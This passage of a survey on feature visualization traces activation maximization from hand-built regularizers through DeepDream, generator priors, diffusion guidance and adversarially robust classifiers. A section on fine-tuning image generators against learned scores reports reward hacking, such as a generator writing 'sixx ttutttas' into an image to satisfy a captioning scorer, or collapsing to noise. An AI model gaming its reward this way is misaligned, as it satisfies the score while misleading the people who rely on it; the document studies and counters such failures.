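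They also measured how much the penalty reduced accuracy. Making it 100 times stronger raised the average error in the reproduced activations of the first layer from 10.0% to 40.8%, but raised the error in the final layer, which holds the class logits, only from 5.3% to 8.5%. With a much weaker penalty, they matched the deep layers very accurately using images that barely resembled anything natural. Many images, most of them presumably unnatural, must therefore produce nearly the same logits. A regularizer can steer the search towards a natural-looking one with little loss of accuracy, but the logits alone do not distinguish it from the others.

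In *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015) extended the method to activation maximization, which also needs a limit on contrast because higher contrast alone can raise the activations. They capped each pixel's intensity at twice a typical value. The cap alone left many pixels stuck at the limit, so they added a penalty on the sixth power of intensity. Doubling a pixel's intensity multiplies that penalty by 64, so the penalty is small for ordinary values and large for extreme ones.

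Yosinski and colleagues took a more direct approach. They alternated between a step up the gradient and an operation r that makes the image slightly more regular:

x ← r(x + η · ∂a/∂x)

Here a is the unit's activation and η is the step size. Pixel values are again relative to the average training image, so zero means the average colour at that position. They tried four operations, each aimed at a different defect:

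- Decay multiplies every value by a number slightly below 1. It prevents a few extreme pixels from dominating the picture.
- Blurring averages each pixel with its neighbours, which removes high frequencies. To save time, they blurred only once every few steps.
- Clipping by size sets the faintest pixels to zero. Without it, the whole background fills with patterns, because almost every pixel can contribute a little to the activation.
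- Clipping by contribution sets to zero the pixels that matter least to the activation. Measuring this exactly would take a separate run of the network for each of more than 50,000 pixels, so they estimated it by multiplying each pixel's value by its gradient.

Too much decay caused the search to fail, and too much clipping made the pictures harder to interpret. In the fooling-image experiments, Nguyen and colleagues noted that reducing the step size effectively strengthens the regularization, because decay and blurring act equally strongly at every step, however small the step is.

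Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations of settings and selected four that complemented each other. One emphasized broad shapes, for example, and another showed a sparse set of important regions. They reported that a person who saw the pictures from all four could nearly always guess the class. A viewer could make out the gorilla in the gorilla image, though the pictures were far from photographic.

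### DeepDream, jitter and multiple scales

The images that made activation maximization famous came from Google in June 2015. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) started from noise and changed the image to maximize a network's "banana" output. This did not work well on its own, but it worked well when they also required the image to have statistics like those of natural images, such as correlated neighbouring pixels.

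Mordvintsev and colleagues then gave the network a photograph, chose a layer, and changed the photograph to strengthen whatever that layer had detected in it. *Feature Visualization* gives the objective as the sum of the squared activations in the layer. The gradient of a² is 2a times the gradient of a, so the most active units are amplified most. If a cloud looks slightly like a bird, each step makes it look more like one, and the bird units respond more strongly. After many steps, a detailed bird appears in the sky. Amplifying early layers produced strokes and ornament, and amplifying later layers produced whole objects, mostly animals, because the network had learned mainly from pictures of animals. Some were hybrids, which Mordvintsev and colleagues gave names such as "Pig-Snail" and "Camel-Bird".

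Google soon released the code as DeepDream, and a small art movement grew up around it (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018, *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*). The pictures are weak evidence about what unconstrained maximization would find, because the starting photograph provides the composition and the objective rewards many units at once. Mordvintsev and colleagues also started from noise, repeatedly enlarging the result and processing it again, and a network trained on pictures of places filled the frame with intricate architectural patterns. The repeated enlargement must have helped shape these images, although Mordvintsev and colleagues describe them as purely the result of the network.

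DeepDream's most influential contribution to later work was jitter, which shifts the image by a small random distance before each step. In effect, the search now maximizes the average activation over many shifts:

x* = argmax_x E_τ[a(shift(x, τ))]

where τ is the random distance and E_τ is the average over its possible values. Suppose a pattern alternates between light and dark from one pixel to the next, and raises the score when its light pixels fall on certain positions of the network's grid. A shift of one pixel puts the dark pixels there, and the pattern lowers the score instead. Over many steps the two effects largely cancel. A dog's ear is much wider than one pixel, so it survives the shift. Odena and colleagues show the difference in DeepDream images: keeping the network at a fixed position gave severe artifacts, and moving it at each step reduced them.

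Working at several image sizes has a similar effect, because a pattern that fits the pixel grid at one size no longer fits after the image is enlarged. Mahendran and Vedaldi also used jitter and found that it brought out larger and crisper structures, most clearly in activation maximization.

### Random transformations and a different coordinate system

*Feature Visualization* sorts the regularizers into three families. One family, frequency penalties, includes total variation and blurring. Blurring shrinks high frequencies more than low ones, so it works like an L2 penalty that is heavier on finer detail. These penalties reduce noise, but they also weaken real edges, which consist partly of high frequencies. A bilateral filter, which smooths a picture while preserving its edges, does slightly better.

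The second family, transformation robustness, generalizes jitter. For most of the article's images, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert ran 2,560 steps. Before each step they moved the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and moved it again by up to 8 pixels. An image can keep a high score under these transformations only if the score doesn't depend on exactly how its pixels line up with the network. Even small transformations were very effective, especially when combined with a method that reduced high frequencies. The third family, learned priors, replaces the hand-written rules with a model of real pictures, such as an image generator.

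The article's main technical contribution is a change of coordinates. In the two-feature example, the new coordinates are z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = x₂/0.1, which measure each feature in standard deviations. The score becomes 2z₁ + 2z₂, so its gradient weights both features equally. This changes the direction of the search but not the score of any point. A step of length 1 from the class mean in these coordinates leads to (1.71, 0.17) in the original units, with a score of 6.8. Reaching the 24.1 that the ordinary gradient reached in one step would require moving both features about five standard deviations.

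For images, the equivalent coordinates are the strengths of the waves that make up the picture, scaled so that all frequencies have equal energy in natural images. A step in these coordinates changes broad shapes more and fine detail less. The red, green and blue values of a pixel also tend to rise and fall together, so Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert measured these correlations in the training images and removed them. The pictures looked much better and developed faster, and adding random transformations improved them further.

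A change of coordinates does not alter which image has the highest score, so it is not obvious why the final pictures differ. *Feature Visualization* leaves open whether the new coordinates only speed up the search or lead it to a different local peak. Ordinary gradient ascent kept improving as the number of steps increased exponentially, which suggests that it was very slow and had not converged. But the new coordinates seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns even with every other regularizer switched off.

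The recognizable pictures are what a search of limited length finds when it starts from noise and more readily makes changes that are common in photographs. They may not be the highest-scoring images, even among those the constraints allow, because a longer or differently directed search might find a less natural image with a higher score.

### Which constraints mattered most

In most comparisons from the time, suppressing high frequencies did the most to make images recognizable. Yosinski and colleagues' best single combination of operations blurred the image every four steps, applied a decay of 0.01% per step and did no clipping. They used it for most of their published images, so their three operations other than blurring contributed little or nothing to those images.

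In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) compared several published methods on the same classes. To avoid favouring their own method, they used classes for which earlier papers had printed images. Total variation alone gave pictures as good as total variation with jitter, and better than those from earlier methods. Blurring worked equally well if they combined it with jitter and gradually reduced the blur during the search. Heavy blur at the start helped the search find a coherent overall shape, and reducing it later let sharp detail form.

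Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed images from layer activations with no, weak or strong regularization. They showed 13 people two versions at a time and asked them to pick the one whose content was easier to understand. Some regularization was better than none for every layer in the study, and strong regularization was clearly better for very deep layers.

This evidence is subjective. Apart from the small study with 13 people, the researchers judged the images by eye. *Feature Visualization* concedes that really fair comparisons are hard because each method has several settings that affect the result. The study measured only how easy the images were to understand. Researchers did not begin to test whether such images help people predict what a unit responds to until 2020.

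Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune compared the earlier methods and found that they still produced unnatural colours and repeated fragments despite these constraints, such as several ostrich heads without bodies. Penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels doesn't prevent the repetition, because an image with several smooth ostrich heads is about as smooth as an image with one.

They proposed two remedies. The first concentrates the search on the middle of the picture. It begins with heavy smoothing, which tends to produce a single blurred object, and then sharpens mainly the central pixels. The second starts the search from an average of real photographs instead of noise. They sorted the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class into ten groups by their activations in a late layer, then averaged 15 photographs from the middle of each group. For bell peppers, the ten starting points produced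 different pictures, including a single red pepper on white, several red peppers together, and green peppers on the plant. The pictures had much more natural colours and fewer stray fragments.

### What the constraints add to the picture

When a constrained search produces a recognizable pepper, its structure could come from the network or from the constraint. *Feature Visualization* describes a spectrum from weak constraints to strong ones, with dataset photographs at the strong extreme. Under weak constraints, the image can show what actually excites the unit, including patterns that never occur in real pictures. Stronger constraints give more realistic images, but these may contain things that merely accompany what excites the unit.

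When regularizers only penalize neighbouring pixels, there is a strong case that the recognizable structure comes from the network. Yosinski and colleagues obtained beetles with structure spanning more than 100 pixels, using regularizers that acted only on nearby or individual pixels. A blur contains no information about beetles, so the arrangement of the parts must come from the network's weights. Yosinski and colleagues argue from this that classifiers learn more about whole objects than the fooling images had suggested, and that earlier searches failed because their substitutes for log p(x) were too weak.

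Mordvintsev and colleagues found a mistake in a network in much the same way. Their optimized images of dumbbells included muscular arms, perhaps because the training photographs never showed a dumbbell without someone holding it. Their preference for correlated neighbouring pixels could not have added the arms. Mahendran and Vedaldi similarly think that large green areas in some of their reconstructions probably reflect the network, since their smoothness penalty treats all colours alike.

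The remedies for repeated fragments are more open to doubt. Concentrating the search on the centre makes a single central object likely, whether or not the unit's activation depends on the number or position of objects. The result looks more typical because most ImageNet photographs have one central object, but the people who designed the constraint supplied that fact about the dataset. Starting from an average of 15 photographs also provides a layout and colour scheme before the search begins. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune present the coherent pictures as evidence that classifiers learn the global structure of objects, but the starting images weaken that argument.

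The starting image only partly determines the result. When they started from an average of wild dogs, cows and giraffes and maximized "ostrich", the search produced ostriches. When it started from a stuffed pepper, it drew a whole one. When it started from a blend of two photographs of different types, it usually settled on one type and redrew the details. In other cases the starting image had more influence than the unit. A search for "fishing reel" that started from a picture of a fish added more fish and no reels. Some images optimized for "grocery store" got a higher score for "custard apple" or "fig". They expected that an unregularized search would have made "grocery store" the top class, so the constraint and the starting image must have lowered its score considerably.

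The 2017 essay *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* makes a broader criticism. It argues that regularization is itself an act of interpretation, which happens before anyone looks at the picture. On this view, the method represents the inside of a network with natural-looking images because people can read those, and it leaves out whatever has no natural-looking equivalent.

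Mahendran and Vedaldi accept this restriction, arguing that networks process natural images, so how they behave on anything else is of comparatively little interest. That is reasonable for understanding a photo classifier in normal use, but much less so for predicting what an optimizer will find when nothing keeps it near normal inputs, because the restriction excludes inputs unlike natural images.

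Yosinski and colleagues chose their constraints by reviewing images from 300 combinations of settings and keeping four that gave recognizable ones. Mahendran and Vedaldi preferred to set the strength of their penalty partly by looking at the results. Both groups already knew what a gorilla or a flamingo looks like. Their success shows that the networks contained enough information to produce recognizable images of such things under the right constraints, but not that someone who couldn't recognize the right answer would have found those constraints.

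## 2016–2026: image generators as the constraint

From 2016, researchers replaced the hand-written rules with a much richer constraint, a second neural network that had learned to draw realistic pictures. In *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) searched for an input that would make this generator draw a picture the chosen unit responded to. They no longer changed the pixels directly.

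Their generator, G, turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a picture. Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained it by running photographs through a classifier, CaffeNet, recording the activity in its sixth layer, and training G to reconstruct each photograph from that activity. Each reconstruction had to match the photograph in its pixels and in the activity it produced in CaffeNet. G was also trained to produce pictures that a second network, the discriminator, could not distinguish from photographs. Training a generator against a discriminator in this way is the basis of generative adversarial networks, or GANs.

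The search is then for a code h:

h* = argmax_h [a(G(h)) − λ‖h‖]

where a is the unit's response to the picture G(h), and λ is 0.005. Both networks' weights stay fixed, and the gradient passes from the unit through the picture to the code. Nguyen and colleagues also kept each number in the code within a range based on the codes of real photographs, which substantially improved the pictures.

The pictures gained natural colours, fine texture and, often, a single coherent object. When G generated pictures from the activity of an earlier, convolutional layer, repeated fragments returned. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that each number in such a code affects only a small part of the picture, so nothing determines whether the picture contains one robin or four. In the sixth layer, each number depends on the whole picture.

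They chose the search settings that gave the best-looking pictures, much as Yosinski and colleagues had done with hand-built rules. Even among pictures that a good generator could produce, they found no correlation between how strongly a picture activated its unit and how recognizable it was.

### From one extreme picture to many

Optimizing through the generator still tended to produce the same composition from different random starts. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, the result was nearly always a close-up against a green background. These images closely resembled the nine training photographs with the highest cardoon scores, but were much less varied than cardoon photographs picked at random.

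In *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, Nguyen and colleagues tried to sample from a class instead of maximizing. Each step changes the picture x as follows:

x_{t+1} = x_t + ε₁ · ∂log p(x_t)/∂x_t + ε₂ · ∂log p(y|x_t)/∂x_t + N(0, ε₃²)

The ε₁ term moves the picture towards pictures that are likely regardless of class. Nobody can write down p(x) for photographs, but we can get an approximate gradient from a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove noise from pictures. If R(x) is the network's denoised version of x, the gradient is roughly (R(x) − x)/σ², where σ² is the variance of the noise used in training. The ε₂ term moves the picture towards the target class, as in ordinary activation maximization. The last term adds random noise.

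Without noise, the rule climbs to a nearby peak and stays there. With small steps and the right amount of noise, it keeps moving, and over time it visits pictures roughly in proportion to their probability given the class. Suppose a class contained just two pictures, with probabilities of 51% and 49%. A search for the most probable picture would always return the first, while a sampler would return the second almost half the time.

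The theory only partly explains the results. When applied to pixels, the rule produced blurry pictures that barely changed over hundreds of steps, so Nguyen and colleagues applied it to the generator's codes. Their best version used weights of 10⁻⁵ for ε₁, 1 for ε₂ and 10⁻¹⁷ for ε₃, which adds almost no noise. More noise often made the pictures worse. The variety seems to have come mainly from the ε₁ term. With that term at zero, a search for "planetarium" stayed on one picture. At 10⁻⁵ it moved from one planetarium to another, and at much higher values it drifted into generic pictures that did not show planetariums.

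These pictures were more varied than those from the 2016 search, but less varied and less recognizable than photographs. A separate classifier, Inception, recognized the intended class in 59.6% of them, compared with 76.1% of photographs. Pictures of the same class scored 0.23 on a measure of similarity to each other, compared with 0.10 for photographs.

Nguyen and colleagues then replaced the classifier with a network that writes captions, and searched for images that would get a given caption. The results were often reasonable, such as a red or a blue car on request, but some unrecognizable images also scored highly for their caption. A learned prior therefore does not always prevent fooling images. Nguyen and colleagues thought one reason was that the captioning network was easy to fool.

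### Guidance in diffusion models

Diffusion models made sampling practical for detailed pictures. Such a model learns to predict the noise that someone has added to a photograph. To draw a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, steered this process with a classifier. At each step they drew the next, slightly cleaner picture from

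N(μ + sΣ · ∂log p(y|x_t)/∂x_t, Σ)

where μ and Σ are the mean and variance that the diffusion model proposes. The three parts of the earlier rule are all here: μ moves towards likely pictures, the gradient moves towards the class, and the random draw adds noise. Dhariwal and Nichol trained the classifier on noisy photographs, because it has to judge unfinished pictures.

The number s is the guidance scale. Multiplying the gradient of log p(y|x) by s amounts to sampling from a distribution proportional to p(x) · p(y|x)^s. At s = 1 this is Bayes' rule, so in theory the samples are typical of the class. Higher values of s more strongly favour pictures to which the classifier assigns a high probability. If the classifier assigns a probability of 0.9 to a corgi facing the camera and 0.6 to a half-hidden one, the term p(y|x)^s favours the first by a factor of 1.5 at s = 1 and about 58 at s = 10.

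Dhariwal and Nichol measured the effect on 256-by-256-pixel ImageNet pictures. Precision is the share of generated pictures that fall in the region occupied by real photographs, and recall is the share of real photographs that fall in the region occupied by generated pictures. FID measures the distance between the generated set and the real set as a whole, so lower is better.

| Diffusion model | Guidance scale | FID | Precision | Recall |
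|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without class labels | No guidance | 26.21 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Trained without class labels | 1 | 33.03 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Trained without class labels | 10 | 12.00 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Trained with class labels | No guidance | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Trained with class labels | 1 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Trained with class labels | 10 | 9.11 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

For the model with class labels, a scale of 10 raised precision from 0.69 to 0.88 and cut recall by about half. FID, which reflects both, was best at a moderate scale. Too much optimization here reduced variety rather than producing alien patterns.

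The model without labels behaved differently. At the theoretically correct scale of 1, the classifier gave the intended class a probability of about 50%, but people looking at the pictures did not see that class. At a scale of 10, the probability rose to nearly 100% and the pictures did match. Dhariwal and Nichol report that they could raise the scale by an order of magnitude without getting adversarial examples. In this range, giving the classifier's score more weight brought the pictures closer to the concept.

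*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) raises the possibility that classifier guidance does well on FID partly because it follows a classifier's gradient, as an adversarial attack does, and FID also relies on a classifier. In the paper's alternative, which uses no classifier, the diffusion model makes one prediction with the class label and one without, and the method exaggerates the difference between them. This also produced very high-quality pictures, so the improvement from guidance does not seem to depend on fooling a classifier.

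### Training the generator to raise a score

In all these methods the generator's weights stay fixed, so the search can only choose among images the generator already tends to produce. From 2023, researchers also trained generators to raise a score, which lets the optimizer change the constraint.

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that generates images from text prompts. Its method, DDPO, generates a batch of images, scores them, and adjusts the model's weights to make the denoising steps that produced high-scoring images more likely. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) instead passed the scorer's gradient back through the generation process to the weights. This was more than 200 times faster than DDPO on one aesthetic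 score.

That score comes from the LAION aesthetics predictor, which learned from 176,000 human ratings of pictures on a scale from 1 to 10. Black and colleagues describe it as a linear model on top of CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. The predictor is therefore a direction in CLIP's internal activity, much like a value feature in a language model.

Training raises this score more than guidance does. For the prompt "wolf", Stable Diffusion's pictures averaged 5.95. Guidance that used the predictor's gradient raised the average to 6.14, and training with DDPO raised it to 6.63 after 20,000 scored pictures.

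At first the changes were often improvements, or at least matters of taste. Black and colleagues' pictures of animals went from naturalistic to looking like artistic drawings. Clark and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of scores for beauty and human preference. It almost always drew "a raccoon washing dishes" correctly, while Stable Diffusion did so less than half the time. When they trained for longer on the beauty score alone, the pictures became near-copies of one high-scoring image.

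Other scores led to different failures:

- Black and colleagues rewarded pictures that were hard to compress. The generator first added sharp edges and fine detail, and eventually drew only high-frequency noise. Clark and colleagues tried a similar score, and on the way to strong texture their generator drew an octopus with more than eight arms.
- To reward pictures that matched their prompts, Black and colleagues had LLaVA, a model that describes pictures in words, write a description, and they scored its similarity to the prompt. For prompts that asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write the answer into the picture. One showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas".
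- After training on a model of human preferences, Clark and colleagues' generator sometimes drew elaborate pictures even when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.
- When they rewarded an object detector's score for strawberries, the bowls of fruit contained more and more strawberries as training went on.

The noise and the turtles are different kinds of failure. Noise really is hard to compress, so that optimizer found a true maximum of an exact score, but one that nobody should want to maximize. The learned scorer in the turtle case scored the picture incorrectly. The noise still shows the limits of the generator as a constraint, because a generator trained on an enormous number of ordinary pictures stopped producing them once training rewarded something else.

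Researchers call such results reward hacking. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) defines it as the score rising while people judge the pictures worse. Asking people is slow, so both 2023 teams used a second scorer as a check. Black and colleagues trained on ImageReward, a preference model, and tracked the LAION score. For the prompt "four wolves in the park", the LAION score began to fall within 25,000 scored pictures, a decline they considered neither severe nor unreasonably fast.

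In Clark and colleagues' results, training Stable Diffusion on HPSv2, a model of human preferences, raised its HPSv2 score from 0.2695 to 0.3536. Training it on PickScore, a different preference model, raised its HPSv2 score only to 0.2870, about a fifth of that gain. The two scorers partly reflect different tastes, so not all of the missing gain is error. But they may also share mistakes, because both are fine-tuned versions of the same CLIP model, so some of the gain that carried over may not be real improvement either.

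### Which countermeasures worked

Black and colleagues used early stopping. For each method, they looked through the saved versions of the generator and kept the last one before the pictures deteriorated. This works if someone can recognize deterioration, but as *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* notes, it doesn't remove the cause.

A more principled option is a KL penalty, which language-model training also uses. The objective, as *GARDO* (2025) presents it for image generators, is in essence

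E[R(x)] − β · KL(p ‖ p₀)

where R is the score, p is the distribution of pictures from the trained generator, p₀ is the distribution from the original one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible p is proportional to p₀(x) · exp(R(x)/β). If R is log p(y|x), this becomes p₀(x) · p(y|x)^{1/β}, the distribution that classifier guidance aims for at a scale of 1/β. A weaker penalty therefore acts like a larger guidance scale, and as β approaches zero, only the highest-scoring pictures remain.

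*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that the penalty can slow the loss of variety, but that training with it requires more computation and the results depend heavily on β, which researchers have to find by trial and error.

Clark and colleagues left Stable Diffusion's own weights unchanged and trained a small set of additional weights. They could then move the generator part of the way back to its original state by multiplying the additional weights by a number below 1. They compared this simpler remedy with a KL penalty and early stopping, training on HPSv2 and evaluating with PickScore, and found that it worked best.

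Their attempts to restore variety directly were less successful. Randomly switching off up to 95% of the beauty scorer's units during training did not prevent the collapse. Rewarding differences between pictures in the same batch made them more varied, but it lowered the beauty score and could make the pictures overly stylized.

Later work got better results by correcting specific faults in the score. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that generators trained on many different scores produced pictures with visible artifacts. Combining several scores only partly helped, but adding a small scorer trained on curated examples to penalize artifacts made the pictures significantly more realistic. DiverseGRPO, a method listed in the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), increases variety by giving extra reward to pictures from small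 clusters and applying a stronger KL penalty early in the generation process. It raised a standard measure of diversity by 13% to 18% without loss of quality.

These repairs all depend on someone noticing the fault. People can spot an artifact or a row of identical pictures at a glance, so they can collect examples and train against them. A fault that looked fine to them would not get into the curated set.

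### Does the realism come from the generator?

Unlike a blur, a generator may contain much information about what objects look like, so a recognizable picture made with one is weaker evidence about the unit. The unit may only select the subject, while the generator supplies everything that makes the picture look right.

Some of the 2016 results fit this objection. Nguyen and colleagues got their best pictures from CaffeNet, the classifier that G had learned to invert. The pictures were worse for GoogLeNet and worse still for ResNet, although both are more accurate than CaffeNet. If the pictures reflected only what the units had learned, more accurate classifiers should not have produced worse pictures. Nguyen and colleagues offer another possible explanation, that gradients pass less reliably through deeper networks.

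In a more direct example, Clark and colleagues prompted the generator for one animal, such as a mouse, and trained it until the classifier ResNet-50 labelled the pictures as cats. The pictures gained cat-like textures but mostly kept the shape of the original animal. If the prompt had been "cat", the same training would presumably have produced a whole cat, and an observer might have concluded that the classifier's cat unit required a cat's shape.

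Newer methods often rely on the generator even more. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a text prompt that makes Stable Diffusion draw a picture that activates the chosen neurons. Stable Diffusion supplies everything the prompt doesn't specify. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that going through a prompt loses information, and that this loss can make the method ineffective for units inside a network. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which visualizes features inside a diffusion model, starts its search from a picture that the model drew while the same feature was artificially strengthened. This is a sensible way to get clear results, but the starting picture already contains much of what the search is meant to find.

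Feature visualization without a generator still has problems. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) report in *VITAL* that current visualizations are often unrecognizable, with repetitive patterns and artifacts. Their method makes an optimized image's internal features follow the same distribution as those of real images, so it also relies on an outside source of realism.

The best evidence against the objection is an experiment that Nguyen and colleagues designed to test it. They trained three new classifiers, each on 1,000 normal ImageNet classes and 1,000 altered copies of them. To make the altered copies, they cut the photographs into quarters and reassembled them in random order for the first classifier, swapped the colour channels for the second, and blurred the photographs for the third. They then used the same generator on all three classifiers. Units for normal classes produced normal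 pictures, and units for altered classes produced cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out detail. A generator that made every picture look realistic would have removed these differences.

They also examined classes for which the method failed to show a whole object. Only 2% of the "school bus" training photographs showed the bus in a standard view, compared with 31% for "table lamp", which had produced good pictures. They then moved the standard views of five such classes into separate classes and retrained the network. The new units gave standard views, including an entire school bus with wheels and windows, so the generator had already been able to draw one.

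Changing the classifier can also improve the pictures without changing the generator. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) guided a diffusion model with a classifier trained to resist adversarial inputs. People clearly preferred the resulting images to those made with an ordinary classifier for the same class and from the same starting noise.

The unit therefore influences what the generator draws, including its layout, colour and sharpness. But in these tests the unit's score could only select among pictures that the generator could draw, and those included almost no static. The generator kept the search away from static without changing how highly the unit would score it.

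## 2019–2026: robust classifiers and search at many resolutions

From 2019, researchers changed the network as well as the search. They found that plain gradient ascent on classifiers trained to resist adversarial inputs produced recognizable pictures.

### Adversarial training

When Nguyen and colleagues retrained networks on fooling images, each network saw a fixed collection of images made against earlier networks. Adversarial training instead makes new adversarial inputs throughout training, always against the current weights. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as

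min_θ E_{(x,y)} [ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, x is a training photograph and y is its correct label. The loss L is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. S is the set of allowed changes, for example all changes that move no pixel value by more than ε. The inner maximization searches for the allowed change that raises the loss most, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to lower the average of these worst-case losses.

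For each batch of photographs, the procedure is:

1. Start from the photograph, often with a small random change added.
2. Move every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, then move any value that is now more than ε from the original back to that limit.
3. Repeat step 2 several times.
4. Update the weights on the altered photographs, using their original labels.

Training therefore includes a short search much like activation maximization for every photograph, and the network learns to label the results correctly.

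The inner search isn't guaranteed to find the worst change, because the loss has many local peaks. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times around each of several test images and got very similar final losses every time, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. Their CIFAR-10 network was still 46% accurate under their strongest attack.

The earlier two-feature example, with class means at (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), shows what this does to a classifier. An attacker who can shift each feature by up to 0.2 can move feature two from 0.1 to −0.1, the other class's average. Any weight on feature two now does more harm than good, so the best linear classifier against this attacker uses only feature one.

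| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Result of one gradient step of length 1 from the class mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | 92% | 44% | (1.10, 1.10) |
| Feature one only | 84% | 79% | (2, 0.1) |

The second classifier's gradient step ends one standard deviation from the class mean, compared with ten for the first, so it still gives a fairly typical example. The second classifier's ordinary accuracy is eight percentage points lower, because feature two did carry information about the class.

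### Robust and non-robust features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that real image networks rely heavily on features like feature two. They defined a feature as any function f of the image, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if that average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. In the example, both features have an average of 0.71. The attack lowers feature one's average to 0.57 and feature two's to −0.71, so feature two is useful but non-robust.

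To test this on photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a version of CIFAR-10 that contained mainly robust features. For each training photograph x, they took another photograph at random and changed it until it produced nearly the same activity as x in the last layer before the logits of an adversarially trained network. They gave the result x's label. Patterns that this network ignored should have stayed as they were in the random photograph, where they had no connection to the label. The researchers built a non-robust dataset in the same way with an ordinary network. They then trained new networks on each dataset without adversarial inputs and tested them on the original test photographs. In the table, attack size is the overall norm of the change to the image.

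| Training | Normal accuracy | Attack of size 0.25 | Attack of size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the original photographs | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on the original photographs | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, on the robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, on the non-robust dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the robust dataset gave a fairly robust network, so vulnerability depends on the data as well as the training method. The last row covers the non-robust dataset, whose images tended to look like the random starting photograph rather than the class in their label. A network trained on these images still classified most normal photographs correctly.

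A second experiment showed the same thing more directly. Ilyas and colleagues adversarially altered each photograph slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled it as that class. To a person, the resulting dataset looks mislabelled, with pictures of dogs under "cat" and "truck". A new network trained on it correctly classified 63.3% of normal CIFAR-10 photographs, where guessing would give 10%. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the figure was 87.9%.

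Visible features of the new class might have leaked into the altered photographs, and a follow-up analysis by Gabriel Goh found a small amount of leakage. But Ilyas and colleagues also ran a version in which each class always received the label of the next one, so a classifier relying on visible content would consistently give the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the nine ImageNet classes.

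They concluded that networks use patterns that predict the class but that people do not notice. Training rewards accuracy, so it does not favor an ear or a tail over any other pattern that predicts equally well. Some of what looks like noise in an adversarial input is therefore information about the class, and a regularizer that makes a picture readable may hide it.

The experiments show that adversarial changes can consist of such patterns, but not that they always do. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial inputs from which a new network cannot learn to classify. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such inputs "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) challenges Ilyas and colleagues' account by comparing robust and non-robust features across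 different ways of training a network.

### Plain gradient ascent on robust classifiers

If non-robust features cause the noise, removing them from the network should make regularizers unnecessary. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) by maximizing single units in the last layer before the logits. They started from noise or random photographs and used no smoothness penalty, random transformations or image generator.

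The results from an ordinary network often resembled the starting image or contained abstract patterns, while those from an adversarially trained network showed recognizable features such as stripes or red limbs. Optimizing the same unit from different starting points produced the same feature, which also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most strongly. Engstrom and colleagues also used jitter and rotation with an ordinary network, but judged the images much less clear than those the adversarially trained network produced without them.

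They found a similar difference when they matched the activity of a whole layer. In an ordinary network, they could make one photograph produce nearly the same activity as a completely different one while barely changing how it looked. In a robust network, the activity came close only when the picture began to resemble the target. This held even for changes much larger than those used in training.

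Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, generated pictures of whole classes by raising the class score of a robust network. They too dropped the regularizers and the generator, but they kept two constraints:

x = argmin L(x′, y) over images x′ with ‖x′ − x₀‖ ≤ ε

The search started from an image x₀, drawn at random from a normal distribution fitted to the training photographs of class y, and had to stay within a distance ε of it. The starting image was blurry but already had roughly the colours and layout of its class. For ImageNet, ε was 40 and the search took only 60 steps.

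A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values between 0 and 1, so a distance of 40 allows a typical change of about 0.10 per value. The adversarial training had used distances of at most 3, or about 0.008 per value. The search could therefore go 13 times as far as any attack used in training, and the pictures were still recognizable. In another demonstration on the nine-class dataset, Santurkar and colleagues started from photographs of other classes and set the limit to 300. Two images can be at most 388 apart, so this limit barely constrained the search, and the results still resembled the target class.

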